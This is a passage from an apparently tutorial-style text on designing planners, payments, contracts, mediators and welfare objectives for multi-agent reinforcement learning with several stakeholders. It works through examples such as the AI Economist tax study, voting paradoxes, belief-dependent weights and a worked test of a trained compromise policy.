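2. Taxes begin with a maximum rate of 10%, and the limit rises over 27 million steps. During this stage the planner sets rates almost at random, so the workers learn to respond to many different schedules.
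3. The planner gradually begins to choose rates that raise welfare, and the workers continue to adapt. Training with taxes takes a billion steps in all.

The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rate at each income level:

tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight the planner gives to people above that income, a describes the shape of the income distribution, and e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly income responds to tax. In a one-step economy that met the formula's assumptions, the trained planner's taxes were almost the same as the formula's.

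In the full economy with four workers, the trained planner beat the Saez tax by over 8% on weighted utilitarian welfare and over 12% on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%. The researchers tried many elasticities for the Saez tax and used the best, so a poor estimate didn't put it at a disadvantage.

The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins also reduced the earnings of the two least skilled workers, who never earned that much. The most skilled worker built less and bought less wood and stone from them, so prices fell. The elasticity estimated from the simulated tax records by a standard method was 0.87, but the Saez tax worked best with an elasticity of about 3. If G were 0.4 and a were 2, those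 elasticities would give tax rates of 26% and 9%.

The workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 39 and 160 coins and zero on everything else. A worker who earns 160 in each of two years pays 121 in total, but one who earns 320 in one year and nothing in the other pays 60.5. The trained planner's schedule allowed this because its highest rates applied to middle incomes. The researchers did not see the strategy under a version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. Welfare was still higher under the trained planner, because it had learned its schedule while the workers were avoiding tax.

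### What later work found

The planner in the AI Economist is a neural network that can adjust taxes to what it observes. Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced all its observations with constant values and found no effect on performance, although they used only three random seeds. A fixed tax schedule may therefore be enough in this economy. They also compared planners on three social dilemmas, including the orchard and river games. In two of the three, a simple ε-greedy bandit did at least as well as the AI Economist. The bandit usually repeats the incentives that have worked best so far and occasionally tries others at random. Designers should try a simple search over fixed rules before they train a second network.

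*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) kept a learning planner but added a model that predicts how the population will respond. In the four-worker economy, this planner achieved significantly more equality than one trained with standard PPO, at about the same productivity.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive". The ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen welfare function and on responses the simulation leaves out, such as moving abroad. Rawat also points out that Zheng and colleagues did not name the equilibrium training should reach or test whether different starting points would lead to the same taxes. The two versions of the paper give some reason for concern on this point, since the 2020 planner set a higher top rate than the alternatives, whereas in the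 2021 four-worker economy the highest rates fell on middle incomes.

Later simulations are much larger. Rawat describes one with up to 10,000 households and another with a government and 1,000 households. In the second, income per head was four times as high under the trained government's policy as under the Saez tax. A gain of that size from tax policy is hard to believe as a forecast, and probably reflects features of the simulator.

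### Paying individual agents

A tax applies the same schedule to everyone. A planner that knows less about the whole economy but can deal with agents one at a time might offer each a payment for a particular task. Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, trained a manager to do this with self-interested workers:

worker's reward for finishing a task = its own value for the task + the bonus, if this is the assigned task

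manager's reward = sum over assigned tasks that workers finish of (manager's value − bonus)

In one of their environments, a worker values its favourite resource at 1 and the others at 0. The manager earns 3 for each resource collected under a contract, and can offer a bonus of 1 or 2. A bonus of 1 only matches what the worker would get from its favourite, so the manager has to offer 2 to be sure the worker will collect something else, which leaves the manager with 1. The worker can decline the contract, and gets the bonus only if it finishes the task.

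The manager doesn't know the workers' preferences or skills, so it estimates them from what each worker does and how often that worker has completed tasks at each bonus. In the experiments, the manager learned to motivate workers to do tasks they liked less, and it adapted when the team changed. But the standard workers followed fixed rules. A worker that could also learn might pretend to dislike a task to get a bonus of 2 for something it would have done for 1.

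Bonuses reduce the manager's reward and the workers' gains don't increase it, so training teaches the manager to pay as little as possible. This reward suits a company that hires contractors, but it is not a welfare function. If a city used it for payments to residents, it would count the money residents receive as a loss.

Other methods learn the payments from the agents' learning process. MetaGrad, for example, calculates how a small change in the incentives would alter the agents' next update and, through it, the planner's payoff. In a comparison by Gasztowtt and colleagues, MetaGrad did worse than all three simple bandit methods in every environment.

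The agents can also pay one another without a planner. Willis and colleagues note that setting a payment for every joint action in every state is burdensome. An agent can instead take a share in another's future returns, as an investor does, which requires only one number for each pair. This looks like an altruistic reward in training, but the stakeholder must then actually receive the share.

### Contracts that any agent can refuse

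*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) studies contracts that move reward between agents without changing the total. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if nobody vetoes it. In one example, an agent that defects pays the other 1.5. The landowners' payoffs under such a contract would be:

| | Neighbour leaves the strip | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
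| **Leave the strip** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Build** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Leaving the strip is now better whatever the neighbour does. Any payment above 1 has this effect, whereas the planner's fee had to be above 2 because half of it came back to the owner who paid. Each owner expects 2 without the contract and 3 with it, so both have a reason to sign.

A contract could instead commit an agent to particular actions. According to the 2022 paper, no agent would agree to clean the river under such a contract, since cleaning brings no reward. The designer would also have to specify "cleaning" as a complete policy. If agents can transfer reward, the others can give some of theirs to the cleaner for cleaning, and the cleaner can learn how to do it.

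A voluntary contract can be unfair. Suppose a developer owns one strip and a resident owns the other, and the developer's proposal also requires the resident to pay 0.9 on signing. The developer would get 3.9 and the resident 2.1. The resident would still be slightly better off than without an agreement, so a self-interested agent acting for the resident would sign if it expected no better offer. The right to make the proposal is therefore valuable, and the designer should decide who has it.

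Language models can now draft such agreements. *CoopEval* (2026) tests the contracts and mediators they propose in four social dilemmas by checking how often the designs would make the cooperative outcome stable. The landowners' table is a small example of that check, and a designer can run the same check on any contract before training agents under it.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that coordinates the agents' choices. The simplest mediators only recommend actions, while stronger ones act for any agent that hands over its decision. A recommendation would not be enough for the two driverless cars in the first section. If a mediator ran their daily coin toss, the car sent to the beach road would get 2 if it obeyed and 3 if it joined the other car on the motorway.

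Now suppose each car may delegate its choice to the mediator. If both delegate, the mediator tosses the coin, and each car averages 4. If only one delegates, the mediator sends that car to the motorway, and the car that refused gets at most 3, so it would have done better by delegating. If the other car refuses and takes the motorway, a car that delegates still gets 3, the same as without a mediator, so neither car risks anything by delegating.

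*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) gives a mediator less control over actions. In its games, one agent leads at each step and the others respond predictably. The mediator chooses who leads. The paper's example is a council with a rotating president, who sets policy while the members react.

Two of their games have these payoffs:

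| Game | Leader's action | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | 3 | −2 |
| Chicken | Go straight | 7 | 2 |
| Chicken | Swerve | 2 | 7 |
| Chicken | Brake | 6 | 6 |

An episode has four steps. The mediator tries to maximise the smallest of the agents' returns. With two agents, the smaller total would be:

| Who leads and how | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
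|---|---|---|
| One agent always leads, selfishly | −8 | 8 |
| The agents alternate, selfishly | 2 | 18 |
| The agents alternate, fairly | 6 | 24 |

Taking turns as leader removes the inequality between the agents, but selfish leaders still waste much of what they could have earned. The mediator therefore has to influence how agents lead as well as who leads, which it does in three ways.

The method first estimates every agent's future return under each possible leader, then chooses the leader under whom the worst-off agent's estimated return is highest. On its own, this step only avoids the worst leaders.

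The mediator also keeps a running total of what each agent has earned. In Chicken, a leader who goes straight moves 5 points ahead, so the mediator tends to let the other agent lead next. If that agent also goes straight, the first leader gets 7 + 2 = 9 over the two steps, less than the 12 it would have earned from two steps of braking. Because leading is valuable, agents learn to behave fairly to keep the role.

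That incentive disappears at the last step, when the leader has no future leadership to lose. A leader could then go straight and get 7 instead of 6. Once agents expect this, they may stop behaving fairly at earlier steps too. The mediator can therefore transfer reward between the agents after the last step, up to the largest difference between their payoffs. A transfer of 5 would leave the selfish leader with 2. If the leader behaves fairly, the mediator transfers nothing.

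Dodwadmath and Maghsudi trained groups of two and four agents for 200,000 episodes, with five runs of each version. The full method reached the best possible result in Chicken and came close in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the mediator must choose leaders in the right order and every leader must cooperate. It did better than a fixed leader, alternating leaders and a vote among the agents. Without the final transfer, the method came second overall, but agents defected at the end. Voting gave erratic results because selfish agents often failed to agree on a leader.

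They also tested a game in which a leader chooses which resource the group collects. One kind gives the leader a reward of 5 and the follower 1, while another gives both 4. When every agent had a selfish option, only the full method consistently led to fair choices. When some agents had no selfish option, a simpler mediator could succeed with two agents by choosing the right leader, but it struggled with four.

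Their proof of convergence assumes that the environment is fully known, that leading is always better than following, and that each leader has exactly one action that maximises its chance of leading again. It also assumes that followers react only to immediate reward, but real council members might accept a short-term loss to embarrass the president. The researchers list more strategic followers, and games where following is the better role, as future work.

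### Choosing the planner's goal

A planner that leaves everyone's interests alone still needs a goal of its own, and the choice of goal can change which rules look best. The AI Economist compared tax policies using formulas chosen in advance. The Saez tax always beat the US federal schedule on weighted utilitarian welfare, but the federal schedule often won on equality times productivity.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the participants should vote on the planner's goal, in repeated rounds. They illustrate this with an apple-picking game in which the planner maximises:

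η × total return + (1 − η) × smallest return

They set η to the agents' average selfishness, on a scale from 0 to 1, but report no experiments. With policies P, Q and R from the first section, the planner would choose R when η is below 1/6, Q when it is between 1/6 and 1/3, and P when it is above 1/3. If selfishness varies evenly from 0 to 1, η will be about 0.5, so the planner will choose P. Stakeholder 3 gets 1 from P and 4 from R, yet becoming more selfish would raise η and so favour P even more. A selfish person who expects to be worst off should want the planner to raise the smallest return. The designer should therefore ask participants which goal they prefer instead of inferring it from their selfishness.

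Karten and colleagues let simulated workers vote each year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, after each had written a campaign platform. They report that voting raised welfare further, but a majority could still outvote a minority that does badly every year.

### Real people and the right to refuse

The tax results depend on how simulated workers respond, and real people may respond differently. In the 2020 simulations, the AI Economist improved the balance between equality and productivity by 16% over the Saez tax. Zheng and colleagues then tested a trained tax policy on paid participants recruited online, who played a simple game that resembled the simulation. The balance, which was the main measure, was about the same as under the Saez tax, although weighted welfare was higher. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to any real economy.

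Simulated workers also get far more practice than people do, with up to a billion steps under many different taxes. Karten and colleagues tried to make theirs more realistic by giving a language model census-based incomes and short biographies. One biography describes an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The census data make the income distribution realistic, but they aren't evidence that a real entrepreneur would change their hours as the model does. In one version, workers who are dissatisfied with the tax also lose utility, so the attitudes in the biographies affect which tax looks best.

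In most of these simulations, agents cannot leave. The AI Economist transferred 46% more wealth from the most skilled worker to the others than the alternatives did. In reality, that worker might move away, and the planner never had to learn to respond to that. If participation is voluntary, the designer can require that each stakeholder get at least their return at the disagreement point.

Some schemes are called voluntary but pressure parties to join. Rawat describes a climate simulation in which regions can join a club that commits its members to cut emissions and imposes tariffs on everyone else. The club sustained itself, but the tariffs also made staying out more expensive. Its designers caution that a uniform tariff could act as a carbon tax on poorer regions unless richer ones share money or technology.

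Letting everyone refuse also has a drawback, because it protects whatever advantages people already have. Suppose a developer would gain 4 by putting up a building that floods residents downstream, who would lose 6. Under a voluntary contract, the residents have to pay the developer at least 4 not to build. With a compulsory fee on building set just above 4, the developer doesn't build and nobody pays anything. The total return is zero in both cases, but under the contract at least 4 moves from the residents to the developer. The designer therefore has to decide whether the developer is entitled to build before calculating the disagreement point.

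## When the combined objective produces an outcome no stakeholder wants

A designer can choose the rewards, the welfare function and the incentives with care and still train a policy that every stakeholder complains about. "Nobody wants this" can mean three different things:

- The outcome is no one's first choice.
- The outcome is Pareto-dominated, so an alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.
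- The outcome is worse for everyone than having no agreement.

An outcome may be good even if it is no one's first choice, as with policy Q from the first section, which has returns of 8, 6 and 3. Stakeholders 1 and 2 prefer P and stakeholder 3 prefers R, but neither P nor R dominates Q, and the Nash rule selects Q. Choosing a policy with returns of 7, 5 and 2 would be a mistake, because all three stakeholders would be better off under Q.

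If an outcome is worse for everyone than no agreement, another joint policy usually dominates it, because a joint policy can often imitate what the parties would do separately. An exception can arise when parties who cannot agree each obtain a machine of their own, a possibility Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a paper on machines with several owners. If each party would get 5 that way, R's returns of 4, 4 and 4 are worse for everyone than no agreement, even though no joint policy on the list dominates R.

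### What maximising welfare guarantees

A welfare function is strictly increasing if it rises whenever one stakeholder's return rises and nobody's falls. If a policy π maximises such a function W over all joint policies, then no other policy dominates π. A dominating policy would give everyone at least as much as π and give someone more, so its W would be higher than the maximum, which is impossible.

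The proof covers sums and Gini functions with positive weights, and the Nash product when everyone's gain is positive. It does not cover maximin, which scores returns of (4, 4, 4) and (4, 4, 9) equally and might choose the dominated policy. The Nash product has the same problem if one stakeholder's gain is zero under every policy, because all the products are then zero. Breaking ties in favor of the largest sum fixes the problem in both cases.

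The proof doesn't require the stakeholders' returns to be on a common scale. Multiplying stakeholder 3's returns by 10 can change which policy wins and may be very unfair, but it can't make a dominated policy win, so a dominated result is a sign of some other fault. The proof also doesn't guarantee that each stakeholder does at least as well as they would without an agreement. The sum selects P, which gives stakeholder 3 a return of 1, even if stakeholder 3 could get 2.8 alone.

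Critch also proves a converse for two parties. If the designer can choose at random between policies before the start, every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of the expected returns. Suppose three policies give returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No weights make (4, 4) best, and a coin toss between the other two policies dominates it, with expected returns of (5, 5).

### How a dominated outcome gets back in

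The proof depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail: W uses the stakeholders' true returns, the search covers every joint policy, all the agents maximise W together, and training finds the maximum.

The rewards may be wrong even if everyone answered honestly, because a reward fitted to pooled comparisons can reverse a unanimous preference (see the section on voting). *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the original example, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* re-examines it. The example uses a linear reward, which adds a fixed amount for each unit of each feature. In a land-use version, traders gain 1 from each new office and each new bus stop, while residents lose 1 from each office and don't care about bus stops.

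| Plan | Change in offices | Change in bus stops | Traders' return | Residents' return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +10 | 30 | −20 |
| B | +10 | +10 | 20 | −10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | +2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose people compare A, B and C, and traders supply 60% of the answers. A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each by 60 to 40. To match these results, the Bradley–Terry model would need the same reward gap for all three pairs, which is impossible because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two. The best fit makes the gap between A and B equal to the gap between B and C. A has 10 more offices than B, while B has 10 more offices and 10 more bus stops than C, so the two gaps can be equal only if bus stops add nothing to the reward. The learned reward therefore counts only offices and ranks D below C, although both groups prefer D.

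In the published construction, people do compare a pair like C and D, but the two options are so similar that the comparison barely affects the fit, and the error remains. More data of the same kind would not help. Rawat notes that the result holds for a broad class of fitting methods, and that the fitted reward can also contradict majority preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines what is lost by imposing the unanimity and majority conditions.

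The search may also leave out good joint policies. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) analyses value decomposition, in which each agent learns a score for each of its own actions and the method treats the sum of these scores as the team's value. Suppose two water companies each have a broken pump. A repair costs its owner 1, and a failure of the water supply costs each company 5. The table shows their combined return:

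| Actions | One working pump is enough | Both pumps must work |
|---|---|---|
| Both repair | −2 | −2 |
| One repairs | −1 | −11 |
| Neither repairs | −10 | −10 |

If one pump is enough, a company's decision to repair raises the total, averaged over the other company's two choices, from −5.5 to −1.5. If both pumps must work, it raises the average from −10.5 to −6.5. The gain is 4 in both cases, so both companies repair under the method in either system. When one pump is enough, this gives each company −1, while a single repair would give one company −1 and the other 0. The scores can't represent that one repair makes the other unnecessary. The paper proves that QMIX, a more flexible method, also fails to distinguish the two systems.

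A shared policy restricts the search in a different way, as in the vote on the town square. When agents learn separately from their own rewards, none of them maximises W, which is why the two landowners build on the flood strip. Training may also stop far from the maximum, or an agent may keep revising its plan, like Pitis's agent, which puts off work every day.

### Voting issue by issue

Majority voting can produce a combination that nobody chose if people vote on each part separately. Suppose three stakeholders in a town vote on a park, a library and a tram line. One wants only the park and the library, another only the park and the tram, and the third only the library and the tram. Each project passes by two votes to one, so the town approves all three.

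*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that voting on issues separately can produce a combination of outcomes that no voter chose. With 13 voters and three yes-or-no issues, the winner can be the only one of the eight combinations that nobody voted for. With 11 voters and four issues, YYYY (yes on all four) can win every vote by 6 to 5 although nobody voted for that combination and its opposite, NNNN, is the most popular.

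Real elections have also produced winning combinations that few or no voters chose. In 1990, voters in Los Angeles County decided on 28 state propositions, and none of about 1.8 million voters chose the full winning combination. This is unsurprising, since there were 268 million possible combinations. A better example is a set of three environmental bond issues on the same ballot. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% of voters chose, while 26% voted for all three bonds and 25% for none.

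Brams and colleagues stress that people may still like a combination that none of them ranks first. Whether YYY is a good result for the town depends on how the projects interact. Suppose first that each stakeholder gets 1 for every decision that matches their wishes. Then suppose instead that the town can afford only two projects, and that building all three would lead to a damaging tax rise:

| Result | Returns if only matches count | Returns if the town can afford two |
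|---|---|---|
| YYY | 2, 2, 2 | −2, −2, −2 |
| YYN | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| NNN | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only matches count, YYY has the largest sum and is a fair compromise. Brams and colleagues prove that issue-by-issue majority selects the combination with the most total matches, so the earlier proof implies that no other combination dominates it. If the town can afford only two projects, YYY is worse for everyone than building nothing. The ballots are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which case applies.

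Voting on the issues in sequence lets people respond to earlier results, but it also gives them an incentive to plan ahead. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes* (Xia, Conitzer and Lang, 2011) gives the example of three residents who vote on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court. One resident wants both, but would prefer the court if only one can be built. If everyone votes honestly, the pool passes and the court then fails, because the other two don't want to pay for both. The resident who wants both therefore votes against the pool, and the town gets only the court.

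Much worse results are possible. For ten yes-or-no issues and any number of voters above 200, Xia and colleagues construct preferences under which 969 of the other 1,023 combinations of decisions dominate the winner. Changing the order of the issues does not always help. Their model assumes that voters know one another's preferences and plan perfectly. Trained agents may come closer to this than people do.

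The Kendall Square agents voted parcel by parcel, so their method could produce a map that no stakeholder wants. A park may be worth much less if the next parcel also becomes a park, and no single vote accounts for that. Listing every possible map would be impractical, but a designer could generate a few complete maps and have the agents vote on those.

### Averaging actions instead of adding rewards

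A similar failure occurs when a system averages the actions that stakeholders want. Suppose two villages lie at either end of a 10-kilometre road and must share one clinic. The village at kilometre 0 wants it there, and the village at kilometre 10 wants it at that end. The average is kilometre 5. If people can walk at most 2 kilometres, a clinic at kilometre 5 is useless to both villages:

| Clinic's location | First village's return | Second village's return | Sum |
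|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometre 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kilometre 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kilometre 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the rewards before choosing an action would put the clinic at one end or the other. The sum is the same at both ends, but tossing a coin to choose between them would give each village an expected return of 0.5, so the coin toss dominates the midpoint.

Averaging actions works when each stakeholder's return is concave, meaning that each further step away from the preferred action reduces the return by at least as much as the step before. For example, suppose two villages are 10 units apart and each loses the square of its distance from the clinic. Each village loses 25 if the clinic is at the midpoint, but an average of 50 if a coin toss decides which village gets it. A designer who wants to average actions should check that every stakeholder does at least as well under the averaged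 action as under a random choice among the original ones.

Adding values also needs care when the agent will act again later. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an established method called Q-decomposition. Each objective has a learner that estimates the long-term value of every action, and an arbiter adds the estimates and chooses the action with the highest total. The learners must base their estimates on what the arbiter will do next. Researchers call it the illusion of control when a learner instead assumes that its own preferred actions will be chosen.

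To see why, suppose a robot has one package, worth 10 to whichever of two villages receives it. At each step the robot can deliver the package or wait, and the discount factor is 0.9. If each village's value for waiting is calculated as if that village will get the package at the next step, each value is 9 and the total is 18. Delivering now is worth only 10 in total, so the robot waits. It faces the same choice at every step, so it never delivers and both villages get nothing. No policy has a total return of 18, because that sum combines returns from two futures that can't both happen. If the calculation instead reflects that only one village can get the package, waiting is worth at most 9 in total and the robot delivers at once.

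### When stakeholders have different beliefs

The Pareto proof uses each stakeholder's expected return, but stakeholders may disagree about how likely each outcome is. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, although neither cares about the colour.

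Before seeing the cake, Alice and Bob would both accept a bet that gives her the whole cake if it is red and him the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet but only 20 from an equal split.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum will not carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the weighted sum is 30r if Alice gets the cake, 20 if they split it and 30(1 − r) if Bob gets it, whatever the colour. Alice therefore gets the cake if r is above 2/3, Bob gets it if r is below 1/3, and otherwise they share it. Breaking ties by colour doesn't solve the problem. When r is exactly 2/3, for example, the robot could give Alice the cake if it is red and split it if it is green, but Bob would then expect only 18.

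Critch and Russell show that the weights have to change as the robot makes observations. After each observation, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to it. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the cake is then worth 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it to Bob, so the robot honours the bet. When everyone has the same beliefs, the relative weights never change and Harsanyi's fixed sum is correct.

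*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the idea with a simulated agent on a frozen lake. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed 20% of moves would slip. When every move did succeed, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. By that point, the second owner's weight relative to the first's had fallen to 0.8⁸, or 17%, of its initial value.

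When the ice really was slippery, the agent slipped on its first move. The first owner had thought this impossible, so their weight immediately fell to zero. A stakeholder can lose all influence through one overconfident belief. Desai and colleagues also note that a party that sees its prospects collapse may be tempted to stop cooperating.

Pitis replies that such bargains are wasteful when the system knows better than the stakeholders. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, the bet gives Alice and Bob an average of 15 each, instead of 20 from splitting the cake, and their combined total is lower whatever the colour. Pitis therefore suggests trying to bring the stakeholders' beliefs into agreement.

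*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test that separates wasteful bets from useful deals. A deal counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and at least one shared belief would make it attractive to all of them. The cake bet fails because Alice would want it only if the chance of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3.

Their example of a useful deal is a start-up that will earn 10 million dollars if it succeeds and lose its initial investment of 1 million if it fails. The founder thinks success is 90% likely but won't risk her own money. An investor thinks it is 30% likely and provides the million in return for half the profit. At 30%, the investor expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million, and the founder gains without risking anything. The deal doesn't depend on the difference in their beliefs. It also passes the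 stricter test in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014), which requires everyone to prefer the deal under each party's beliefs.

Critch's best argument for allowing bets is that they make a joint system more attractive to parties that might otherwise build competing ones. But the method also requires knowing everyone's beliefs, and a NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper doubted that people could or would state theirs precisely enough. For most projects like those described here, a shared simulator is simpler, and the shared-belief test can flag any agreement that amounts to a bet.

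### When nobody's favourite is the right result

Suppose three stakeholders rank four plans as follows:

- Stakeholder 1: b, a, c, d
- Stakeholder 2: c, a, b, d
- Stakeholder 3: d, a, b, c

All three stakeholders rank plan a second, and it beats each of the other plans by two votes to one. Brams and colleagues use these rankings to show that a plan can win every head-to-head vote without being anyone's favourite. Adopting b, c or d instead would give one stakeholder their first choice but leave the other two worse off.

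People often favour balanced outcomes when asked for a compromise. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked adults in the United States to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal lowered the cost of a medical visit by 51 dollars for everyone, while another lowered it by 101 dollars for two groups and 1 dollar for the third. The Nash rule, which multiplies the groups' savings, ranks the equal proposal higher (132,651 against 10,201), while adding the savings gives the other proposal the higher score (203 against 153).

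In scenarios where the two rules disagreed, 116 of 216 answers matched the Nash rule and 37 matched the sum rule. With charts, between 145 and 165 matched the Nash rule. Many participants probably found the numbers hard to follow without charts, since only 56 of 132 answers were correct in scenarios where both rules recommended the same proposal. The word "compromise" may also have encouraged balanced choices, and the participants had nothing at stake.

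A compromise is easier to defend if it is undominated and gives everyone more than they would get without an agreement. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further, arguing in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards its stakeholders have negotiated and accepted, instead of maximising a combination of their preferences. On this view, a high welfare score doesn't justify an outcome that some stakeholders could reasonably refuse.

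Stakeholders may even knowingly choose a dominated outcome. The same NeurIPS reviewer observed that people often prefer a fair result to an unequal one that is Pareto-optimal. Suppose residents and developers are shown two outcomes, one that returns 5 to each group and one that returns 6 to residents and 20 to developers. If the residents still choose the first, their reward function omits something they care about, and the designer should ask them what it is before treating the choice as an error.

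### Testing a trained policy

In this test, which uses invented numbers, the designer has trained a compromise policy that gives residents a return of 60, developers 200 and planners 10.

1. For each stakeholder, train one policy to maximise that stakeholder's return and another to minimise it, with control of all the agents.
2. Normalise every return so that the stakeholder's worst is 0 and best is 1.
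3. Estimate what each stakeholder would get without an agreement.
4. Search for a policy that dominates the compromise.
5. Remove one stakeholder at a time and find the new winner.
6. Vary the weights and scales.

The table gives the returns, with the normalised values in brackets:

| Policy | Residents | Developers | Planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst achievable returns | 20 (0) | 0 (0) | −10 (0) |
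| Best for residents | 120 (1.00) | 50 (0.10) | 15 (0.50) |
| Best for developers | 30 (0.10) | 500 (1.00) | 7.5 (0.35) |
| Best for planners | 80 (0.60) | 100 (0.20) | 40 (1.00) |
| Trained compromise | 60 (0.40) | 200 (0.40) | 10 (0.40) |
| No agreement | 50 (0.30) | 225 (0.45) | 0 (0.20) |
| Found by the search | 80 (0.60) | 300 (0.60) | 15 (0.50) |

The compromise puts all three stakeholders 40% of the way from their worst return to their best, which looks fair. But the developers have a reason to refuse it, because they would get 0.45 without an agreement.

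A lottery provides a first check for domination. Drawing one stakeholder at random and adopting that stakeholder's best policy gives expected normalised returns of 0.57, 0.43 and 0.62, all above 0.40. With n stakeholders, this lottery gives each of them at least 1/n, so a policy that gives everyone a normalised return below 1/n is dominated.

Many people would object to deciding a district's future by lottery, and the developers would still get less than 0.45, so the designer should search for something better. In a small environment, an exact search is possible using the state–action frequencies with which Alamdari and colleagues describe policies. Standard linear programming software can find the policy with the largest total gain over the compromise that doesn't lower anyone's return. If the largest gain is zero, no policy dominates the compromise.

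In a larger environment, the designer can continue training from the compromise policy and add a heavy penalty whenever a stakeholder's return falls below its level under the compromise. A failed search doesn't prove that no better policy exists, so the designer should run it with several random seeds. Suppose the search finds the policy in the last row, which improves the normalised returns by 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10.

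Estimated returns contain errors, so small improvements may not be real. Alamdari and colleagues define a tolerance, ε, and in effect ignore an alternative unless it improves every stakeholder's return by at least that much. With ε at 0.05, the policy found by the search still counts as better than the compromise, but the lottery does not because it improves the developers' return by only 0.03.

The designer can now look for the cause by scoring both policies with the objective used in training. If that objective was the product of the normalised returns, the compromise scores 0.064 and the new policy 0.18. The new policy scores higher, as it should, so the fault lies in the training or in the set of policies that training could reach. Retraining with separate networks, or with one learner controlling all the agents, can help show which. If the compromise had scored higher, the designer would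 need to correct the rewards or the way the objective combines them.

For the removal test, the product of the remaining two stakeholders' normalised returns gives these winners:

| Removed stakeholder | Winning policy |
|---|---|
| None | Found by the search |
| Residents | Best for developers |
| Developers | Best for planners |
| Planners | Found by the search |

Removing the planners changes nothing here, which may mean that they have no influence or that the policy suits them anyway. The designer should therefore also retrain without their reward. If the planners' own return then rises, including their reward was harming them, perhaps because the reward contains an error or makes learning harder.

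The last step shows how much the result depends on weights and scales. The raw sum selects the developers' best policy because their returns cover the largest range. The normalised sum selects the planners' best policy, which scores 1.80 against 1.70 for the policy found by the search. The search's policy wins only if the developers' weight is between 1.25 and about 1.63 times everyone else's. The trained compromise is dominated, so it doesn't win with any set of positive weights.

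The designer should report this sensitivity to the stakeholders. The policy found by the search is the only one in the table that gives all three stakeholders more than they would get without an agreement, although it is no stakeholder's first choice and another policy would score higher under a normalised sum with equal weights.
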